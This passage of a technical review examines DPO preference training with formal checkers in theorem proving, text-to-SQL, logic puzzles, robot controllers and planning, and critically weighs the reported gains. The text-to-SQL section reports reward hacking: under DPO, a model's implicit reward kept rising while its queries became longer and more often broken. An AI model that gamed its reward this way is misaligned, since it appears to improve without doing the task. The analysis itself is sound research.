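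*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) goes further and makes all its DPO pairs from correct solutions. A model finds the key facts that several solutions share and writes a condensed solution around them. The condensed solution is the chosen answer, and the originals are the rejected ones. This is meant to reward reasoning that contains what the answer needs and little else. But the chosen answers again all come from one source and the rejected answers from another, so DPO could learn the style of the rewrite instead.

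### Puzzles and models that call a solver

Logic grid puzzles ask the reader to match, say, dogs with their walkers and walking times from a list of clues. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, trained models to write the clues as code for a solver. They sampled five versions of each clue. A version was chosen if the program so far still allowed the known solution, and rejected if it ruled that solution out or produced an error. (A version that excludes nothing would also pass.)

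They had planned to use DPO, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained that way scored a few points below one trained by SFT on the chosen versions alone. SFT raised the model's accuracy on one set of puzzles from 31.1% to 55.4%, and a search that used the solver to pick among five versions of each clue raised it to 66.8%. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length solved 59.5% in plain language, without a solver.

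The strongest recent results with preference pairs also keep a solver. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained three Qwen models to write programs for Z3, read the results, correct their mistakes and then give an answer. The chosen examples reached the right answer with the help of a meaningful solver call. The rejected ones were wrong, or were right with little support from the solver. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved in all four of its attempts, across 37 benchmarks:

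| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 64.1 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| 9B | 85.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| 27B | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

On ReClor, the 27B model solved 96.0% of problems in all four attempts before training and 98.5% afterwards. DPO made a large difference on this benchmark in 2024, but such a high starting score leaves little room for improvement. There was more room on ZebraLogic, a set of harder grid puzzles, where the share solved in all four attempts rose from 82.5% to 96.5% with SFT and DPO together.

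DPO's own share of these gains is small, and some of it may come simply from longer training. Ganguly and colleagues replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of compute, and tested the 4B model on five hard benchmarks. Average accuracy was 58.5% after the original SFT, 59.1% after more SFT and 60.3% after DPO. With either more SFT or DPO, the model solved 44% of problems in all four attempts. The conditions must have differed from those of the main test, which reported 97% average accuracy, because even perfect scores on the other 32 benchmarks could not raise the average that high. The comparison between the three methods is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

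### Using the solver only as a teacher

A model can also learn from a solver and then work without one. *LogicReward* (2025) uses a theorem prover to check individual steps of written reasoning and selects training examples based on the results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these data beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on tests of logical reasoning and inference. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, and counts a conclusion as established only if a solver confirms that it follows from earlier ones. This method improved the accuracy of four models on three benchmarks.

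*Logic-Verified GRPO* is the closest comparison with the FOLIO experiment. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logical reasoning with two versions of GRPO, then tested it on FOLIO and PrOntoQA. One version used Z3 to check each reasoning step and rewarded the valid ones. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with both versions. The model, training method and form of the answer all differ from López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the checker, but it shows that a model of that size can improve at FOLIO's kind of reasoning. A direct test would keep López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix's models and DPO, but have the model generate both answers in each preference pair and use Z3 to check which conclusion follows from the premises.

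## Do preference pairs help a theorem prover choose its next step?

Proof search in Lean spends most of its time on tactics that don't lead to a proof. In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a prover on about 82,000 problems for 21,364 days of processor time, and only 1.5% of that time went to problems it solved. A prover that chose its next tactic better would waste less time. The search produces examples for training such a prover, because Lean runs every tactic and the search tree records successes alongside failures.

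### How best-first search uses the model's probabilities

Best-first search keeps a queue of unfinished proof states and always works next on the one with the highest score. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, take the score directly from the language model. If L tactics lead from the theorem to a state, the state's score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first tactic, p₂ to the second, and so on. The setting α controls how the search treats long proofs. The search then repeats three steps:

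1. Take the state with the highest score from the queue.
2. Sample a few tactics for it from the model. In its benchmark tests, BFS-Prover samples two.
3. Run each tactic in Lean. An error ends that branch, a valid tactic adds a new state to the queue, and a tactic that leaves no goals completes the proof.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so when α is 0, each extra tactic lowers the score and long proofs move down the queue. Suppose one state is reached from the theorem by a single tactic with a probability of 0.2, and another by four tactics, each with a probability of 0.5. When α is 0, the scores are −1.61 and −2.77, so the search continues from the first state. When α is 0.5, the scores are −1.61 and −1.39, so it continues from the second.

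*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) runs the tactics for a state in order of their average log-probability per token. It also keeps one node for each distinct proof state, so a tactic that leads back to an earlier state creates no new work.

The model's probabilities therefore determine which tactics Lean runs and which states the search explores further, so preference training changes both.

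### From a search tree to preference pairs

Take the theorem about adding three numbers in reverse order. After the first tactic, the goal is c + (a + b) = c + b + a. Suppose that the search tries three tactics from there:

| Tactic | Result in Lean |
|---|---|
| rw [Nat.add_comm a b] | The goal becomes c + (b + a) = c + b + a, and one more tactic finishes the proof |
| rw [Nat.add_comm b c] | Error, because the goal does not contain b + c |
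| rw [Nat.add_comm c (a + b)] | Valid, but the goal goes back to a + b + c = c + b + a |

Xin and colleagues build each preference pair from two tactics tried from the same state. The chosen tactic is part of the finished proof, and the rejected one caused a compiler error. They train with the ordinary DPO loss, and the pairs are on-policy because the prover generated the failed tactics itself. The tactic that restores the original goal does not appear in these pairs because Lean accepted it.

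### Compiler errors as rejected examples

Xin and colleagues at ByteDance trained BFS-Prover, published in February 2025, mainly by expert iteration, in which they repeatedly searched for proofs and trained the model on those that Lean accepted. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 900,000 formal statements without proofs. In each round, they first removed the statements that the model could already prove with its most confident tactics, so that only harder proofs entered the training data. In one example they give, the average proof length rose from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one.

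After ten rounds, they trained a model by SFT on all the proof steps collected, then trained it further with DPO on the compiler errors. The table shows the percentage of MiniF2F test problems solved. A pass is one complete search, and a problem counts as solved if any pass finds a proof.

| Passes per problem | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.58 | 64.98 |
| 2,048 | 70.38 | 70.83 |

The test set has 244 problems, so DPO gained about one problem in each row. Xin and colleagues call the improvement consistent because the DPO model led at every number of passes. But both models' results varied by 3 to 4 points from one sample of passes to another, many times the size of the gain. The comparisons at different numbers of passes also draw on the same searches, so their agreement adds little evidence.

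More searching had a much clearer effect than DPO. Going from 64 to 2,048 passes raised the SFT model's score by 5.8 points, or about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, about 30% more passes would give the same 0.45-point gain as DPO.

One likely reason for the small gain is that invalid tactics waste little search effort. Lean rejects such a tactic at once and the branch ends, so it wastes only one call to the model and one to Lean. The settings may also have limited DPO's effect. Xin and colleagues set β to 10, which is very high, so the weight on a pair falls to 1% once the gap h reaches 0.46. At that point, the chosen tactic has become only about 58% more likely relative to the rejected one. Such light training is unlikely to damage the model, but it also can't change its choice of tactics much.

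### MiniF2F since BFS-Prover

BFS-Prover's best score was 72.95%, from pooling searches with three values of α. This was a record at the time, but the strongest provers have since solved the whole benchmark. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reached 93.03% with 2,048 attempts per problem, writing whole proofs without a tree search. A month later, Mistral AI's open model Leanstral 1.5 reached 100%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*.

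PutnamBench, a harder set of 672 problems from a university competition, remained difficult for only a little longer. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports a score of 587. By late August 2026, the page for Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* listed all 672 as solved, at an average of about $74 per problem.

MiniF2F can still distinguish between small provers. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a step-by-step prover from scratch with modest computing power, and it solved 50.8% of the test problems in 16 attempts. But Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, warn that results from different systems are not interchangeable, because provers differ in their libraries, search budgets and even in what counts as one attempt. An attempt by Pythagoras-Prover is a single text, while one pass of BFS-Prover can involve 1,200 tactics. Comparing BFS-Prover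 with and without DPO avoids this problem because only the training differs.

### Valid tactics that waste the search

Step-by-step provers still have advantages. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (2025), which introduced BFS-Prover-V2, describes a competition problem where one tactic from that prover achieved what took DeepSeek-Prover-V2 over 2,000 lines. The tactic calls an automatic simplifier, and a prover that has the current goal in its prompt can predict when such a tool is likely to work.

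In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) adapted the 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 to optimisation, the mathematics of finding the minimum of a function. They first had language models translate textbooks on convex and real analysis into Lean, then used the proofs for SFT. After this training, the prover solved fewer optimisation problems than before, even when they removed the proofs it predicted least well from the training data.

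Li and colleagues attribute this to a difference between valid and useful tactics. The model had learned to write tactics in the style of the textbooks, and Lean accepted them, but they often brought the proof no closer to completion. A useless valid tactic is worse for the search than an error because it adds a state to the queue, which the search may then explore. OptProver tries four tactics per state. If all four are valid every time, a single useless state can lead to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 more within three levels.

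To teach the model to avoid such tactics, Li and colleagues give every tactic in a search tree a utility:

| Utility | Name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proven | The tactic is on a finished proof |
| 1 | Stagnant | Lean accepts it, but the search finds no proof from there within its budget |
| 0 | Invalid | Lean returns an error |

Their example of a stagnant tactic comes from this inequality, where all the numbers uᵢ and vᵢ are positive:

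Σᵢ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ + vᵢ) ≥ 0.

Each term of the sum is non-negative by itself, so a good plan is to prove that and add the terms up. A tempting alternative is the rule Finset.sum_add_distrib, which splits the sum in two:

Σᵢ (uᵢ log(uᵢ/vᵢ) − uᵢ) + Σᵢ vᵢ ≥ 0.

The first sum can be negative, even though the split looks like progress because the second sum is obviously positive. With a single term, u = 1 and v = 2, the first sum is log(1/2) − 1 = −1.69, and the total reaches 0.31 only after adding v = 2. A prover that tries to show both sums are non-negative will therefore never finish.

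Li and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that the split makes the proof impossible to complete. The new goal is equivalent to the old one, and a later tactic could join the sums again. Lean therefore accepts the split, and only the outcome of the search can show that it was a mistake.

In each preference pair, the chosen tactic has utility 2 and the rejected one is a sibling with utility 0 or 1. Stagnant tactics are never chosen over errors, so the loss treats the two alike even though the utility scale has three levels.

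### Less weight for surprising tokens

The second change in OptProver is to the DPO loss. DPO measures how far the model has moved from its reference, and Li and colleagues found that tokens to which the reference model gives a very low probability can make training unstable. They measure surprise by perplexity, which for one token is 1 divided by its probability under the reference model. The weight of token t is

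wₜ = (τ / perplexityₜ)^a, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

(The full formula also adds a small constant to the perplexity.) The exponent a is 1 by default, and the best value of τ in their tests was 1.08, the median perplexity. With these settings the weights are:

| Probability under the reference model | Perplexity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 |
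| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |

The log-probability of a tactic, normally a sum over its tokens, becomes a weighted average:

Σₜ wₜ log π(yₜ) / Σₜ wₜ.

Training uses this average for the chosen and rejected tactics, under both the current model and the reference.

The weighting has a drawback when the correct token is the surprising one. In the addition example, the tactics first differ where the chosen one has a and the rejected one has b. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 0.1 to the correct a and 0.8 to the wrong b. The wrong token then gets about eight times the weight of the right one. Training still penalises the wrong argument strongly, but does little to promote the correct one. This matters most for new definitions and theorem names, which are likely to be surprising at first.

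### What OptProver gained

Li and colleagues tested the prover on 400 optimisation problems from an existing Lean library. Before preference training, they ran two rounds of expert iteration so that the model learned from proofs in its own style. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and Pass@32 is the percentage solved within 32 attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
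| BFS-Prover-V2, the starting model | 13.25 | 32.00 |
| After expert iteration | 28.75 | 50.00 |
| Expert iteration + DPO | 31.00 | 52.00 |
| Expert iteration + DPO with stagnant tactics | 36.25 | 53.50 |
| Expert iteration + DPO with token weights | 36.25 | 54.25 |
| Expert iteration + both changes | 37.75 | 55.25 |

With 32 attempts, most of the gain came from expert iteration, which added 72 solved problems. The full preference method added another 21, of which ordinary DPO accounts for 8. The full method helped more with a single attempt, raising the number of solved problems from 115 to 151. So preference training mainly helped the prover find proofs in fewer attempts, as better tactic choices should.

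The table gives one figure for each setting, without a range. If the scores vary as much as BFS-Prover's did, the differences of one or two points at Pass@32 are too small to rank the methods. The nine-point rise at Pass@1 is harder to attribute to chance.

Adding stagnant tactics as rejected examples raised Pass@1 by 5.25 points overall compared with ordinary DPO, and from 20.14% to 27.08% on algorithm-analysis problems. At Pass@32, the overall gain was only 1.5 points, and the score on convexity problems fell from 62.22% to 60.00%.

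Some separate evidence also suggests that the token weights help. Raising τ to 2.42, which gives full weight to every token with a probability above about 41%, cut Pass@1 from 36.25% to 32.75%. That is close to the 31.00% from ordinary DPO, which does not weight tokens.

Li and colleagues set β to 0.01 for ordinary DPO, a thousandth of the value in BFS-Prover. Their training could therefore keep separating the tactics in a pair long after BFS-Prover's would have stopped, which may also help explain their larger gain.

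Training on optimisation did not reduce the model's performance on other mathematics. Its Pass@32 on MiniF2F matched the starting model's. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, it solved 49 problems with 32 attempts at each, up from 42. These tests compare the final model with the starting one, so they don't show how much preference training contributed.

### When the labels reflect the search

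A model trained on a search tree can learn how the search ran instead of learning mathematics. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) gives a clear example from a program that shortens finished Lean proofs. The program tries tactics from a fixed list in order, stops at the first one that works, and records the earlier ones as failures. A model trained to pick the working tactic from each recorded group was right every time. But so was a rule that ignored the theorem and picked whichever tactic in the group came latest in the list, because the last tactic tried was always the one that worked.

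Bourigault then made the program try the whole list and changed the task to picking the shortest acceptable tactic. The rule's accuracy fell to 0%, while a newly trained model reached 70.1%, or 51.0% without access to the goal. Preference pairs made from the original records contain the same shortcut. DPO on those records did 2.1 points worse than SFT at shortening MiniF2F proofs, although Bourigault does not claim that the shortcut was the cause.

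BFS-Prover samples its tactics from the model rather than taking them from a fixed list, so this exact shortcut cannot arise. OptProver's stagnant tactics are more exposed to a related problem. If a search stops at its first proof, a sibling may have no proof only because the search had not yet explored it. Best-first search starts with the states that the model rates most highly, so such pairs would partly train the model to prefer what it already preferred. In the addition example, the tactic that restores the original goal is one such sibling. It leaves a state only three tactics from a finished proof, and a longer search would succeed from there. Li and colleagues accept that some rejected tactics could lead to a proof with more computation, because they want the prover to favour quick routes.

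The chosen tactics can be poor too. Li and colleagues print OptProver's proof that there are infinitely many ways to rearrange the natural numbers. The key idea is that swapping 0 with n gives a different rearrangement for each n. OptProver uses forms of the tactic "contrapose" 15 times before it reaches this idea. The tactic typically exchanges a hypothesis and the goal and negates both, so using it twice often achieves nothing. If this proof were training data, each of those steps would have utility 2. Wu and colleagues noticed similar clutter in their own data, and they kept searching for shorter proofs of problems they had already solved and trained on those.

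### Measuring how promising each tactic is

CuDIP, a system by Shi and colleagues, scores a tactic by the share of later searches that succeed, instead of relying on a single finished proof. For each proof state, the prover suggests 32 tactics, and ten new searches start from the result of each. Two tactics form a preference pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.5.

Requiring a large gap makes it unlikely that a pair reflects chance. If two tactics each lead to a proof half the time, ten searches for each would produce a gap that large in only about 1% of cases. The threshold also means that the chosen tactic always scores above 0.5 and the rejected one below it, so no tactic can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another for the same state. But the threshold excludes the hardest states, where the prover most needs help. A state produces no pairs if no tactic leads to a proof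 in more than half of the searches.

The searches require a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues score 2,000 states per round this way, which takes up to 640,000 searches. A trained model estimates the scores for the remaining states, so those labels are less certain.

Shi and colleagues train the prover on a curriculum that runs from easy to hard. They measure a state's difficulty by the number of tactics left in a known proof from Lean's mathematical library. The first round of DPO uses states one tactic from the end, the second uses states two tactics away, and so on. After each round, the new prover becomes the reference model, so the loss limits how far the model moves in each round but not over all the rounds.

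The table shows the percentage of MiniF2F test problems solved in one attempt:

| Prover | SFT | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 34.4 | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32.3 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.4 |

Mathstral and Llama improved in every round, and Phi improved in the first three, with total gains of 9 to 11 problems. This is better evidence than BFS-Prover's gain of one problem, though the models started from a much lower level and the study reports no range for repeated runs.

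Shi and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. Mathstral solved 36.4% of the test problems when trained once on the pooled data from all four rounds, compared with 38.5% with the curriculum. The order of training may explain the gap, but in the curriculum an improved prover also suggested the tactics for each new round, and the test does not separate the two effects. After one round, Mathstral solved 35.6% of the problems without the detailed scores and 36.0% with them, a difference of one problem. Shi and colleagues call that improvement significant, but one problem is too few to support the claim.

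### Training a critic on pairs of proof states

Preference pairs can also improve the search without changing the model that writes the tactics. Wu and colleagues used them to train a critic, a second language model that scores each proof state. The search then explores the states the critic rates highest, instead of relying on the probabilities of the tactics that led to them.

The critic learns from two types of pair. In a path pair, both states come from the same finished proof, and the one nearer the end is better. The addition proof passes through four states, counting "no goals", so it yields six path pairs. In a sibling pair, the better state is on the finished proof, and the worse one comes from a different tactic that was tried at the same point and did not lead to a proof. The final training set had about 454,000 pairs. On new pairs from the MiniF2F test problems, the critic picked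 the better state 78.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary best-first search with a mixture in which the critic guided half of the passes. The table gives the percentage of MiniF2F test problems solved:

| Passes per problem | Best-first only | Half guided by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.6 ± 1.0 | 58.5 ± 0.9 |
| 16 | 57.3 ± 0.7 | 62.5 ± 0.5 |
| 64 | 59.2 ± 0.1 | 63.8 ± 0.3 |
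| 256 | 59.4 | 65.9 |

The gains of about five to six points are well outside the reported variation. Xin and colleagues point out that the critic roughly doubles the number of model calls, but four passes with the critic did about as well as 16 without it. The critic is also smaller than the prover, with 1.8 billion parameters against 7 billion.

Some of the gain may come from mixing two kinds of search, since BFS-Prover also solved more problems when Xin and colleagues pooled different search settings. But the critic did lead the search to longer proofs, with an average length of 4.44 during expert iteration, compared with 1.66 for ordinary best-first search.

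### What each rejected example teaches

The four systems reject different things, and each label can be wrong in its own way:

| Rejected example | System | What the model can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic that causes an error | BFS-Prover | Which commands Lean will refuse in this state | Lean already removes them cheaply |
| A valid tactic with no proof found below it | OptProver | Which tempting steps waste the search | A longer search might have found a proof |
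| A tactic that succeeds much less often than another | CuDIP | Which steps make a proof more likely | Many searches needed, and no pairs from the hardest states |
| A state further from the end of the same proof | InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic | Whether the proof is making progress | Pointless steps count as progress |
| A sibling state that did not lead to a proof | InternLM2.5-StepProver's critic | Which of two branches to explore | A longer search might have found a proof |

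Labels based on errors are the most reliable, but they produced the smallest gain. The larger gains came from examples that Lean accepts, which have to be labelled by the outcome of a search. The experiments used different models, settings and problems, so they can't establish a ranking, but we would expect this pattern given how much search each kind of mistake wastes.

The critic's training is also closer to what best-first search requires. DPO only compares tactics from the same state, but the search queue also has to rank states from distant branches. DPO can lower the probability of both tactics in a pair, which may push the correct branch behind unrelated ones in the queue. Path pairs teach the critic to compare states several steps apart.

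Compiler errors may be more valuable to a prover that writes the whole proof at once, because one invalid tactic makes the entire attempt fail and there is no search to try another tactic instead.

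## Does the method carry over to database queries, plans and controllers?

A database query, like a proof written in one go, fails as a whole if any part is wrong. The same is largely true of plans and of controllers, the small decision programs that steer a robot or a car. Checkers can sort a model's outputs into better and worse for all three, so preference pairs are easy to make, but it is less certain that they help. In the largest test on database queries, DPO worked only when the models wrote out their reasoning first, and a later study found the opposite. The main studies of controllers and plans don't compare preference training with simpler alternatives.

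### Two queries with the same result

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In text-to-SQL, the model receives a question and a description of the database's tables, and writes a query. The checker runs this query and a reference query on the database and compares the results.

Suppose a shop wants to know how many customers have ordered tea. Here are two candidate queries:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE item = 'tea'
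SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE item = 'tea'
```

The first counts customers and the second counts orders. Whether the results differ depends on the data:

| Customers on the tea orders | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 2 | 2 |
| Ana, Ben, Ben | 2 | 3 |

With the first set of orders, the checker would accept both queries. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) points out that the two main benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, run each query on a single database. Two queries are especially likely to agree by accident when the result is empty, because very different queries can return nothing. BIRD's default comparison also ignores repeated rows, according to *SpotIt* (2025), so a query that lists Ben twice passes even if the reference lists him once.

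Correct queries can fail too. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that returns the right rows in a different order, although the question specified no order.

### DPO with and without written reasoning

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on BIRD. After SFT on the reference queries, each model wrote 16 queries for every training question. When a model wrote both right and wrong queries for a question, the researchers picked one of each at random as a preference pair for DPO.

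They then repeated the process with answers that reason through the problem before giving the query. For SFT, GPT-4o-mini wrote this reasoning with the reference query in its prompt. For DPO, each model again supplied its own right and wrong answers. The checker still ran only the query, so it did not test the reasoning.

The table averages their results over the ten models. It gives the percentage of BIRD's 1,534 development questions that the models answered correctly with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

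| Form of the answer | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| Reasoning, then query | 59.0 | 61.5 |

After SFT alone, reasoning made almost no difference on average. DPO then lowered the scores of six of the ten models that wrote only queries, but raised the scores of all ten that wrote out their reasoning, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Liu and colleagues also tried changing the loss for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote only queries, using other values of β, an added SFT term and KTO. The best result was a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the same model with reasoning and ordinary DPO.

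Liu and colleagues explain the difference by reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the task. In DPO, the reward is β times the change in an answer's log-probability. When the Qwen model wrote only queries, the reward it gave to its own outputs kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. Its queries also became longer and more often broken:

| | Query only: SFT | Query only: DPO | With reasoning: SFT | With reasoning: DPO |
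|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of query (characters) | 173 | 219 | 178 | 182 |
| Queries that do not run (%) | 2.0 | 19.6 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The best query-only score after DPO was still 59.0%, compared with 58.8% before. Either most of the newly broken queries were for questions the model would have got wrong anyway, or the broken queries were counted later in training than the score was measured.

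Likelihood displacement, in which both answers in a pair lose probability to other outputs, could produce the same symptoms, because two queries for one question often differ in only a few symbols. In one example, the Qwen model gave a very high reward to a wrong token that never occurred in its training data. The reference queries average 44 tokens and the explanations average 404, so two answers that include reasoning can differ in many more places. This account is an inference, but tracking the log-probability of the chosen queries during training would test it.

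The reasoning seems to have helped most with details. Liu and colleagues sorted the Qwen model's errors by hand and counted how many DPO corrected. For errors with missing or repeated values, such as the one in the tea example, DPO corrected 12 of 30 with reasoning and 3 of 31 without. For errors in joining tables, it corrected 18 of 56 with reasoning and 12 of 77 without.

DPO improved the score even when a weak model wrote the explanations. With explanations from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored only 40.9%, and DPO raised this to 59.1%. That is about the same as SFT on plain queries, so DPO mostly made up for the loss caused by poor explanations. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations, DPO raised the score from 57.4% to 61.9%.

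Some of the pairs were mislabelled. BIRD's databases are large, averaging 549,000 rows, and running many queries at once caused some correct ones to time out and be counted as wrong. Spider's databases average about 2,000 rows, so a wrong query can more easily return the same result as the reference query and be counted as correct.

### A result that points the other way

Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, found that DPO did serious harm to a model that always reasoned. They trained a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters in three ways. The table shows its accuracy with greedy decoding, before and after DPO:

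| Form of the answer | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | 83.8 → 84.2 | 56.9 → 57.6 |
| Always with reasoning | 84.6 → 69.1 | 56.9 → 54.0 |
| With reasoning when the model judges it necessary | 85.3 → 86.2 | 57.2 → 58.2 |

The model that always reasoned could still write good queries after DPO. It scored 83.3% on Spider when its answer to each question was the most common result from eight attempts. DPO mainly harmed its single most probable answer.

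The training settings may explain the conflict with the earlier study. Jang and colleagues trained a LoRA add-on with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a β of 0.3, whereas Liu and colleagues trained all the weights with a β of 0.1 and, for most models, a learning rate of 0.000001. LoRA usually tolerates higher learning rates, so the hundredfold difference in rates overstates the contrast. Still, too high a rate can cause likelihood displacement, which would fit the result. The studies also used different models, so the cause remains uncertain. Ten models are stronger evidence than one, but written reasoning clearly doesn't make DPO safe in every setting.

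The model in the third row of the table was trained on pairs that reward brevity as well as correctness. If the model solved a question in all 16 attempts without reasoning, the short answer was chosen, even when the rejected answer was also correct. On most other questions, the chosen answer came from whichever form, with or without reasoning, had succeeded more often. The resulting model wrote about 25% fewer tokens on Spider and 18% fewer on BIRD than the one that always reasoned, and its answers were more accurate.

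*ξ-DPO* (2026) reports a much larger gain on Spider, from 51.0% to 69.0%, with preference pairs that include reasoning. The starting model had already been through SFT but scored over 30 points below the SFT models of Jang and colleagues. Although the two studies used different parts of Spider, a gap that wide suggests that some of the gain came from fixing a basic fault, such as badly formatted answers.

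### Training a model to choose between queries

Preference training can also teach a model to pick the better of two queries. In *KwaiSQL*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a question, two candidate queries labelled A and B, and summaries of their results in the prompt. The chosen answer names the better query, and the rejected answer names the other. Because the queries appear only in the prompt, the loss never directly raises or lowers the probability of writing either one.

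DPO started from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained with GRPO to write queries until it stopped improving. After DPO on the choices, the share of BIRD questions with at least one correct query among 16 also rose, from 81.79% to 82.83%. The model uses the same weights for choosing and writing queries, so training that improves choosing can also make it more likely to write correct queries, though the loss doesn't guarantee this. The gain is about 16 questions, and without repeated runs it could be chance.

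The complete system, which writes 16 queries per question and picks one, answered 74.67% of the questions correctly. Before DPO, the model scored 73.33% with a single query per question. The gain could come from better training, more attempts, or both.

### Ranking controllers by the rules they obey

Preference training from a formal checker began early in robotics. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, applied DPO to driving instructions in the same year that DPO appeared. Their procedure has four steps:

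1. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, writes instructions for a task such as turning right at a traffic light.
2. The model rewrites them using a fixed list of observations and actions, such as "car from left" and "turn right".
3. A program converts the result into an automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. This is the controller.
4. The model checker NuSMV combines the controller with a model of the junction and tests whether any possible sequence of events breaks a traffic rule.

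The 15 rules are written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Two of them are:

- □(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right). The car must never turn right while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right.
- □(green traffic light → ◇¬stop). Whenever the light is green, the car must eventually do something other than stop.

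Before training, the model's controller for a right turn waited for a green light, checked for cars from the left, checked for pedestrians, and then turned. NuSMV found a sequence that breaks the first rule, in which a car arrives from the left during the check for pedestrians and the controller turns without checking for cars again. After training, the controller checked for cars and pedestrians in the same step and satisfied all 15 rules. The procedure always chooses the controller that satisfies more rules, so it would choose the second one in a preference pair.

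Yang, Bhatt and colleagues trained the model on about 3,000 such pairs. The share of rules that its controllers satisfied rose from 60% to 90%, and the model also improved on tasks not in the training data. When they ran controllers in a driving simulator, each of the five rules they report held more often after training.

Ranking controllers by the number of rules they satisfy can favour bad ones. A car that never moves breaks the three rules that require movement but satisfies the other 12, since it can't turn into anyone. The untrained model's controllers satisfied 60% of the rules, or nine on average, so the parked car would rank above a typical one. A controller that turns right without looking for pedestrians could rank even higher, because it might break only one rule and the count treats all rules as equally important. A ranking that compared safety rules first, and used rules about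 progress only to break ties, would avoid rewarding the unsafe turn but would favour the parked car even more.

The guarantee also holds only for the model of the junction. Verification with NuSMV assumes that every action succeeds, and it cannot cover events that the model omits.

The study doesn't compare its method with SFT on the best controllers, so it doesn't show whether the rejected ones helped. Later work suggests that training on accepted examples alone can improve results substantially. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on verified robot programs raised the probability of compliant programs by an average of 30% on unfamiliar kinds of task. *LAD-VF* (2025) uses the share of broken rules as feedback without fine-tuning the model, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules gets a loss of 0.2.

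### Plans that a validator can check

Classical planning uses PDDL, a formal language that describes the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. In a simple domain from *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), a hand moves blocks. One plan is to pick up block b, stack it on c, pick up a, and stack it on b. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty, and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it.

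The validator VAL simulates a plan one action at a time, checking that each action is possible and that the last one achieves the goal (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). If the second step were to pick up `a`, VAL would reject the plan because the hand would still hold `b`. VAL accepts any plan that works, including a wasteful one. To check whether a plan is optimal, *ProtoReasoning* (2025) compares it with the best plan that a planner finds.

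In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write the planning problem instead of the plan. The model translates a description into objects, starting facts and a goal, and the planner Fast Downward then looks for a plan. The chosen answers are reference translations. The researchers made the rejected answers by using a program to damage the references, keeping only the damaged versions that the planner could not solve or could solve only with a much worse plan.

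A typical failure in the logistics domain is a translation that includes the package, the truck and the destination but omits a connection between two places. The file is valid PDDL, but no plan exists because the truck can't travel between those places. In preference pairs of this kind, the rejected translation is almost correct, but its mistake comes from a program rather than from the model itself.

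The table shows the percentage of syntactically valid translations for which the planner found a plan. The last column includes up to five rounds of repair based on error messages from the validator and planner.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | Trained model with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.7 | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
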